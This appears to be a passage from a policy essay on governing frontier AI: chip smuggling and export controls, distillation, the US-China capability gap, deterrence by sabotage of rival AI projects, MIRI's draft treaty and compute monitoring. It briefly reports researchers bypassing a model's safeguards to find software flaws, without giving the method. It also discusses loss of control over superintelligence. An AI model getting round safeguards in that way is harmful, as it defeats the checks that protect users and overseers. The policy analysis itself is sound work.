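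That 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the compute in the country. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody can count undetected shipments. The bottom of the range is close to what indictments and press investigations had already documented.

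Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts that to up to 1.5 million chips.

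The smugglers have faced few inspectors. At a congressional hearing in early 2026, one member said the United States had only 11 export control officers checking on goods abroad, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. Inspections can also fail. American prosecutors alleged in March that a group had shown inspectors replica servers while about $510 million of real ones went to China, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026).

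#### The chips that Washington agreed to sell

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip two generations behind its newest, to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule set conditions including independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

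By the end of May the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips for export to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked for. More than 30% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). An H200 can do about as many calculations per second as an H100, so on Epoch AI's figures, delivery of all these chips would have increased China's end-of-2025 compute by more than 40%. Approved exports would also have added more compute in six months than smuggling had in several years.

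Beijing kept most of the H200s out of mainland China. The companies held back from buying after guidance from the Chinese government, which was promoting domestic chips and reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026)). In November, about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

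A dominant country would have to maintain its policy through lobbying, elections and trade talks for as long as the race lasts, and American policy on chips changed direction twice in twelve months. Supporters of dominance can call the H200 sales one administration's mistake and say that a government that took the race seriously would never have allowed them, but defenders of treaties could make the same excuse for every treaty whose members failed to enforce it.

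#### The chips that China rented

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

The Commerce Department restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than most estimates for GPT-4,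 released in 2023. The limit therefore allows small projects but not frontier training. It applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might still rent smaller amounts in several unconnected places and use them to run models, though not to train a very large one.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. It is too early to know how many will comply.

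The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The paper also cites signs of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

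### The help that a dominant country needs

Even the strongest country cannot run these controls alone. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, and officials in Malaysia or Singapore can monitor local warehouses much more easily than American officials can.

The November rule puts pressure on such countries. It requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Commerce Department says it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion by imposing import restrictions or putting companies on a trade blacklist. There are some signs that governments are responding. Malaysia's trade minister said shortly before the rule came out that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures (The Vanguard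 USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). A South-East Asian country that trades heavily with both the United States and China may be punished whichever one it obeys.

The leader pays something too, as hegemonic stability theory would predict. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. Nvidia replied that demand from other customers would make up the loss. If Nvidia is right, the controls cost little for now, but they would cost much more if the chip shortage ended.

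### Withholding models

The United States has also tried to stop foreigners from using a finished model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The two products share one model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic shut both off for everybody because it could not reliably check its users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

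The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify flaws in software. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that several less capable ones could find the same flaws, among them Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is correct, the order kept foreigners from using a model while they could still get the ability that had worried the government from a Chinese company.

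The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Critics argued that the shutdown had given Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

#### Copying through the front door

Access also matters because distillation can copy a stronger model from a very large number of its answers, without its weights. Better protection of the weights does not prevent this.

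The developer of the stronger model can try to prevent copying by closing suspicious accounts, limiting how much one customer can ask, or hiding the model's reasoning. These measures depend on telling a copier from an ordinary customer. Anthropic could not even tell foreigners from Americans in June, and a copier can spread its questions over many accounts or go through a company in a third country. A ban on all foreign customers would be harder to evade, but it would send those customers to Chinese developers.

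It is hard to say how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models, because a company that copies has good reason not to disclose it. Copying probably does more to keep a follower close behind than to help it overtake, since a model trained on another model's answers mostly learns what that model can already do. This is only mildly reassuring for a hegemonist, whose plan requires a long lead, because copying shortens that lead.

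### How far ahead is the United States?

China appears to be only months behind despite having so few chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so this figure is a rough guide to how far China is behind. On an index that combines the results of many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

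Later results for particular skills, collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, show a longer lag:

| What the tests measured | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These tests measure different things, so they do not show that the American lead grew between May and October. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) did report that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

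The true lead could be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months rather than four. The newsletter Interconnects adds that such comparisons use simple, standard set-ups rather than the coding tools that developers train their models to work with. American companies also have unreleased models that no outsider can test. But Chinese companies may also keep their best models private, in which case China is closer than its published models suggest.

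#### What a few months can buy

A four-month lead would run out before the end of the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner proposed, if China kept the same pace. Even a six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would use up about a third of the lead if every American developer joined in. When only one company pauses, the others preserve the country's lead, but the country as a whole has not stopped for safety.

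A hegemonist's best reply is that chips matter more than test scores. A country with twenty times as many chips as its rival can run twenty times as many copies of an equally good model. Once those copies can do AI research, a lead of a few months might grow very quickly. This is plausible, so the small gap of 2026 may be a poor guide to the gap when it matters. But the lead would grow this way only while the copies were working on more capable AI. If the United States used its chips for safety research instead, it would give up much of the advantage that was supposed to let it pause. Building that advantage would also require the acceleration that people worried about losing control most want to slow down.

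#### Weights that nobody can recall

The government could get Fable 5 taken offline because customers reached it through servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. It could not have done this to a model whose weights had been published.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which performed about as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model could match Mythos 5 around the turn of the year. Export controls would do little to stop people from using it, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

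A six-month lead is still worth having. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool. That is a good use of a temporary lead, and it does not require anyone else to obey. It gives the world a little time to prepare for a dangerous ability but does not stop it from spreading.

### Would rivals let anyone win?

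Suppose the American lead did grow to the two years Aschenbrenner wanted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would wreck the project before it was finished. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI.

They argue that a country racing for superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it could gain a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel out even its rivals' nuclear weapons and leave them at its mercy. A rival government therefore does not need to know how the project will end before responding. It could use hacking to quietly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, aim missiles at data centres. Since each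 side knows that the other could do this, neither should dare to make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they want to make it more stable. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build their AI data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. They have little faith in company promises, and write that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the race between states.

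Katzke and Futerman also expected a race to provoke an attack, but they treated this as a reason to fear war, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of attack will keep the peace. Either view undermines the plan for one country to dominate and restrain the others, because its rivals have more reason to attack the closer it comes to dominance.

#### Where the threat is weak

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attack that everybody can see, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first, based on what it believes an AI project will soon be able to do. That makes it much harder to agree on what would justify a strike. A government could draw the line at a certain amount of compute, at AI that does most AI research, or at some military use. But companies approach all of these thresholds in small steps, and no single step seems serious enough to justify a war.

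If it is unclear what would provoke an attack, deterrence could fail even when both governments act sensibly on what they believe. Suppose that sabotaging the American project would do China 20 units of harm, because it might start a war, and that an American monopoly would do it 100. China should attack once it thinks the project is more than 20% likely to produce a monopoly. If American officials believe China puts the chance at 10% when it really puts it at 30%, they will carry on and China will attack.

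The project may also be hard to detect. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or training a successor model. The decisive step might be a new training method that needs no extra buildings. A rival that cannot tell an ordinary product from a bid for dominance could miss a real bid or attack over a false alarm.

Sabotage may not achieve much either. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places, so losing one data centre might set it back by only months. The attacker would then have to strike again, with a greater risk of war each time. A country that expected to survive the attacks might race anyway.

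The measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose, particularly advance warnings and openness about data centres, would help with some of this. But governments would have to agree on what to reveal and trust what they were shown. That is a large part of what a treaty with inspections would require, and hegemonists say such a treaty is out of reach.

The weaknesses of MAIM do not show that dominance would work. If China could not see an American project well enough to sabotage it, the United States might not see a Chinese project well enough to know whether China was obeying American rules. Anyone who argues for dominance has to assume that American spying is far better than Chinese spying, or that American superintelligence would make it so.

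### Who restrains the leader?

In June the American government stopped the use of Anthropic's newest models with a single letter. No treaty body could act so quickly, and the case shows that the United States can restrain its own companies. But the order covered who could use the models and set no limit on what Anthropic could build.

The government also acted without settled rules. The letter was private and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), gave no specific details of the security concern. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the letter raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to a model. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers because the government asked it to. Axios' *Trump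 administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as an ad hoc regime in which the government had not yet decided what role it wanted.

OpenAI warned that oversight of this kind should not become the long-term default. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. In the meantime, Anthropic offered more voluntary commitments, including earlier government access to its most capable models and work on a shared voluntary industry standard.

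Trump has since rejected a slowdown and said that AI companies should police themselves, and the accord he signed in September contains no binding limit. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a government that will build a lead and then use part of it for safety. The current government wants the lead but opposes the kind of limit that would let it stop. A serious accident could change its mind, and judging by the June order, it could then act within days. Until its position changes, American dominance would hold back Chinese developers, while only their own promises would restrain the American companies closest to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner also hopes that China would accept safety rules from the winner, but it would be difficult to persuade if the winner had refused to impose them on its own companies.

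## How would a limit on training reach countries that refuse to sign?

Unlike American dominance, a treaty would hold the United States to the same rules as everyone else. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit Yudkowsky co-founded, published the full text of a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt the training of more capable general-purpose AI until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

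MIRI believes that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would probably kill everyone, so its proposed treaty has to reach countries that never sign it. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, some third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### What members would give up

The draft sets three training thresholds, which are amounts of compute above which it requires monitoring or forbids the run:

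- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer has to report the run in advance, hand over its code and let inspectors see its data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing, at the site.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may do post-training, which means further training of a model that already exists.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model at all, though the treaty's technical staff can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

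Post-training has a lower limit so that people cannot make large improvements to the powerful open-weight models already in circulation.

Many of the best-known models of 2025 would have broken the main limit. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 says that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. People could keep using these models, since the treaty lets data centres run old models under supervision.

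Members would also have 120 days to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private owners.

### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of full speed. Sixteen of them would then do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Dividing each threshold by that rate gives the time an unregistered cluster of that size would need to reach it. The last column gives the time for a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips.

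| Size of training run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP (limit for post-training) | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for all training) | 5 years | 29 days |

MIRI estimates shorter times for 16 chips, about a week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. Its estimates assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format, in which an H100 works twice as fast. On either set of assumptions, the owner of a small cluster could secretly carry out a training run in the monitored range but would need years for a forbidden one. The owner of 1,000 hidden chips would need only a month, so the treaty depends on somebody finding clusters of that size.

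### How better algorithms erode the limit

The thresholds are set in operations, but a model is dangerous because of what it can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, it falls 216-fold in three years.

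MIRI takes the threefold rate from Ho and colleagues, who estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their 95% range ran from 5 to 14 months, which makes a very large difference to how long the treaty's limits would stay useful:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Fall over three years | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10²⁴ run |
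|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the range) | 6-fold | 10 months |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 67 days |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the range) | 147-fold | 12 days |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 8 days |

The limits could erode more slowly or more quickly than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain appears only in very large training runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly. If they are right, the limits would last longer, because the treaty allows only fairly small runs. But Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the yearly gain was about fourfold, and AI models have since taken over much of the programming at leading companies, which may speed up the search for better algorithms.

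Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. That equals roughly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body might get little warning of the next such invention.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Members would ban or supervise research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Larger runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and work inside some companies to check compliance. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them.

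None of these restrictions would bind researchers in a country that refused to sign. They would need chips for their experiments, but far fewer than it takes to train a frontier model. If they published a better algorithm, it would weaken the limits everywhere, including those on anyone cheating inside a member country.

### What a refuser would face

The treaty would give the United States and China joint control over what non-members can get. They would be the first members of an Executive Council and could add others later. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could veto any decision. MIRI wants these two rivals to control the supply of chips together, unlike a hegemonist, who wants one country to control it.

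Members would need special permission to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a non-member, and under the draft officials would refuse by default. Members would also need permission to sell it any other chip made with technology from roughly the last fifteen years, including the processors in phones and laptops. A non-member could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, but MIRI notes that members could stop this too.

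A country that joined the treaty could own AI chips and run existing models on them, and its requests to buy more chips would be approved by default. MIRI compares this with the offer of peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison is weaker for chip-making machines, because a member could buy those only if the whole Executive Council agreed. The council would weigh the risk that the buyer might build up a chip industry and then leave the treaty.

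Denying chips works best against a country that has few of them and cannot make its own. It would do little against China. If Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling is right, smuggled chips alone would let China reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour if they all worked on one training run. This is only an illustration, because the chips are scattered over many sites, but even 1% of them would need less than five days. The treaty therefore has to include China, and the draft's main offer to China is joint leadership.

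The treaty would also have to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan could hardly sign as a state, because China claims it as a province. MIRI suggests following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but says it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States.

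#### Sanctions and force

If a country trained beyond the limit anyway, members of the agreement could restrict its trade, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacking member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

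Leaving the treaty would give a country no protection. A member would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable all its large clusters and chip-making machines. MIRI admits that such barriers may fail, as they did with North Korea.

The legal basis for attacking a non-member is weak because the treaty does not bind it. The draft relies instead on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one. MIRI also cites precedents such as the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents show that powerful states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but many lawyers would dispute that the force was legal.

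If the United States or China were the violator, it could veto any council finding against itself. The draft lets a single member attack, so the other could still act alone, but doing so would risk nuclear war.

### When shutting outsiders out works

The economist Scott Barrett studied why countries join environmental treaties when no world government can force them to. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he looked for treaties that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Such a treaty is stable, but it may have very few members.

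In an example with ten equal countries, cutting pollution costs a country 30, and each country's cut is worth 12 to every one of the ten. If all ten cut, each gets 120 in benefits, for a net gain of 90. If only three have signed, each has a net gain of 6, and none of them will leave, because the other two would then stop cutting and the gain would disappear. A fourth country already gets 36 from their cuts without paying anything. If it joined, it would get 48 but pay 30, leaving it with 18. So it stays out, and the treaty stalls at three members, although every country would be better off with all ten in it.

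A ban on trade between members and outsiders can change this. Let the ban cost both sides 5 for every pair of countries that it separates:

| Members so far | What an outsider gets | What it would get by joining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | −12 |
| 6 | 42 | 39 |
| 7 | 49 | 56 |
| 9 | 63 | 90 |

When the treaty has six members, a country still does better by staying out and trading with the other outsiders. Once it has seven, each remaining country does better by joining, so the rest join too. Exclusion works only after a treaty has enough members, and before that it can drive countries away.

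The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined a ratification threshold with trade restrictions on non-members. It could take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. From 1990 members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and buying products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it met the protocol's limits. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett credits much of this success to the trade ban.

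Members also paid others to join. In 1990 they set up a fund to cover the extra costs of complying for poorer countries, which already had ten more years to do so. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade ban and the fund came close together, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced those decisions.

### Why AI is a harder case

A country might hope to rule the world by ignoring an AI treaty, a much larger reward than it could get by ignoring the Montreal Protocol, which let it keep making cheap refrigerators. Chemical companies also soon had substitutes to sell to countries outside the Protocol. In the example above, the last country outside the treaty loses 27 by staying out. If it thinks it has a 5% chance of winning a prize worth 1,000, that chance is worth 50 to it, and it will refuse to sign even though every other country has stopped trading with it.

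Members could increase the penalty for refusing, but reducing the refuser's chance of success may work better. If a lack of chips cuts that chance from 5% to 2%, the chance is worth only 20 and the country is better off signing. This is the main reason to think exclusion could work for AI. The ban on trade in ozone-destroying chemicals mostly punished refusers, whereas a ban on chips also takes away what they need to succeed. A chip ban would work only as long as training needs a lot of chips, so the erosion of the compute limit would weaken it too.

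What a refusing government expects from winning the race matters just as much. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would refuse if it understood the danger. It argues that people who expect defections are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. Such leaders might well gamble. For example, a government that considers its own destruction ten times as bad as winning is good would race at a 5% risk but not at 10%.

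The American and Chinese governments would probably sign only after some frightening event or discovery. MIRI concedes that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt. Other governments would see the same evidence, and it might persuade them too. But a ruler who expects to lose a war or face a revolution may accept a risk that a secure government would not, and one such ruler with enough chips could defeat the limit.

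The Montreal Protocol would have delivered most of its benefit to the ozone layer if countries responsible for 95% of the pollution had joined, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, an AI treaty that stops 95% of developers may only postpone the catastrophe. For people who expect AI to cause more limited harm, a few refusers matter less, and the comparison with Montreal holds up better.

Members might also find it hard to keep up the ban. A treaty that stopped large training runs at home would probably leave chip companies with fewer customers and more reason to sell to countries that refuse to sign. The draft lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which would help. But the companies would lobby against such a limit, and American sales of H200 chips to China show how quickly a government can give way.

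### What other plans offer a refuser

MIRI asks countries to give up almost all progress in general-purpose AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less demanding treaty. Developers could keep training above a compute threshold as long as public testing institutes were satisfied with their models, security and management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, member governments would have to pause its development. A country that expected its models to pass would lose little by joining, but the treaty would do less to stop a race than MIRI's proposal would.

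Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals of this kind suggest thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. They also review several ways to attract members, such as sharing AI technology with countries that lack it. The one closest to the Montreal Protocol comes from Robert Trager and colleagues, who want an international body to certify countries that enforce safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China took part, any company hoping to sell AI abroad would want its government to join, but the loss of customers would not matter to a government building AI for its army or secret police.

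*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years and setting up an international laboratory for advanced AI, whose members would share what it produced. This would appeal most to countries with no hope of building such systems themselves, and least to the countries in the lead, which would have to share an advantage they could otherwise keep. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique that tests the plan against Chinese politics, argues that the plan mostly leaves out enforcement and incentives. It also cautions against treating countries as interchangeable, since what tempts a government depends on who holds power in it.

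#### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026 and known as Plan A, describes the largest reward for joining. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, describing its members as "not exactly de-growthers". They want countries to spread safer AI widely during the delay. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the world economy might still double every year. If signatories really could offer that growth, a country that refused to sign would give up enormous wealth for a small chance of winning a race.

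The promise depends on AI being powerful enough to transform the economy but safe enough to share, and on checking almost everyone. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan needs governments to declare about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, using inspection tools that mostly do not exist yet. A single holdout with more than 1% of that compute would make the plan miss its target. Friedman also thinks the plan treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are central.

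A generous treaty can attract members who intend to cheat. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog quotes the claim that, in the scenario, a secret project would not be worth attempting because it would have less than a 10% chance of victory. The reader replies that China might sign and run one anyway, because the treaty would slow the United States even if the project failed. This would make sense only if China lost little when inspectors exposed the project. If exposure ended the treaty's benefits and restarted the race, China could end up worse off than if it had complied.

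#### Starting without the superpowers

Neither the United States nor China currently wants a halt, so a group of middle powers might have to begin alone. They have more leverage than their military strength suggests because they control key parts of the AI chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, two South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. If these countries acted together, they could cut off the supply of advanced AI chips to both the United States and China.

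In this case the countries refusing to sign would be the two strongest in the world, and they could retaliate with tariffs or worse. South Korea and Taiwan also rely on American military protection, so threatening American companies would be very risky for them. Even a successful embargo would work slowly, because the superpowers already own millions of chips that will last for several years. A middle-power coalition could more realistically agree on standards for its own markets and prepare a treaty for the superpowers to join later. By Barrett's logic, it should wait to exclude outsiders until it has enough members that exclusion would make the others want to join.

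### Could enforcement become tyrannical?

An organisation powerful enough to stop every dangerous AI project might also be powerful enough to do many other things. MIRI's draft would have governments track chips, monitor the employment of AI researchers and punish people for teaching or publishing banned research. It treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. One of the two governments in charge runs a one-party state, and neither would be accountable to people in other countries.

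Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten raised a similar objection to Plan A. One compared fighting the dangers of AI by concentrating political power to "unclogging the kitchen sink by burning your house down". Another asked whether police hunting for illegal data centres would take much care to avoid raiding innocent people. A third replied that the police would not need to arrest anyone, since they could close the data centre and send the staff home.

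MIRI argues that the present course endangers freedom more than a treaty would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. MIRI also argues that governments can keep the treaty's mandate narrow. Nuclear inspectors already monitor more than 700 sites around the world without having become a world government. The limits on the use of force serve the same purpose by requiring an attack to end once the danger has passed.

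The reply is fairly convincing for large clusters of chips. They are expensive and few people own them, and inspectors can check what the chips are doing without learning much about anyone's private life. It is less convincing for research, because enforcing a ban on ideas means watching what people write, teach and discuss. A government that already persecutes its critics could easily accuse them of forbidden research.

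The compute limit can stay narrow only if the ban on research works. MIRI says that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers. If algorithms became 27 times more efficient, two to six home computers could do the training that needs 16 H100s today. At 216 times, a single good home computer could. The treaty body would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers or let the limit lapse. MIRI says that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be morally undesirable.

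Better institutions could reduce the danger of abuse. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council reviews every attack, but the United States or China could veto criticism of its own attacks. That draft has no end date, and only the council can amend it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, shares power more widely. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries that the members elect. Most decisions need only a majority.

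A larger council would be slower to act, which is a serious drawback if an illegal project needs only weeks to finish. But it would give smaller countries a better reason to join. A government that distrusts both Washington and Beijing may refuse a treaty that lets them decide when to bomb its data centres, but might accept one in which it can vote on the rules and stand for a seat on the council.

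## Can computing power be monitored in a country that does not cooperate?

A limit on training does little if nobody can tell who is exceeding it. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, depends on finding hidden clusters of about 1,000 chips. A cooperating country can show inspectors its chips and what the chips are computing. If a country refuses, outsiders have to rely on suppliers' records, satellite images, informants and any monitoring features the chip maker built in before the sale.

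### Why regulators look at chips

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but compute requires chips, which have serial numbers and can each be in only one place at a time. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips costs about $300 million at the 2025 price in MIRI's draft (about $30,000 per chip), excluding the building that houses them. It draws about 10 megawatts continuously, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes.

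Few companies can make such chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe how concentrated the industry is. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, and Barten co-wrote the less demanding treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues. The table shows a chip's path from the factory to the data centre.

| Step | Who controls it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
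| Making the machines that print chips | ASML | Refuse to sell or maintain the machines |
| Making the processor | TSMC, for about 90% of the most advanced ones | Count the processors or stop production |
| Making the memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Count the memory units or ration them |
| Joining processor and memory | Mostly TSMC | Register every finished chip |
| Building servers | Manufacturers such as Gigabyte | Record which chips went to which customer |
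| Selling and shipping | Chip designers, dealers, customs officers | Check the buyer or refuse the sale |
| Running the chips | The data centre's owner | Admit inspectors or keep them out |

Everyone in the table except the data centre's owner can act without the final user's consent, if their own government tells them to. Some keep this power after the sale, because chip factories need the machine manufacturers' engineers to maintain their equipment. A bill now before the US Congress would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

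As a last resort, governments could halt the production of AI chips, because only a handful of factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten also judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, since it would be too large and complex. This is the strongest part of the case for monitoring compute, but the companies involved are in the United States or in countries friendly to it, so China could not use them to check on American developers.

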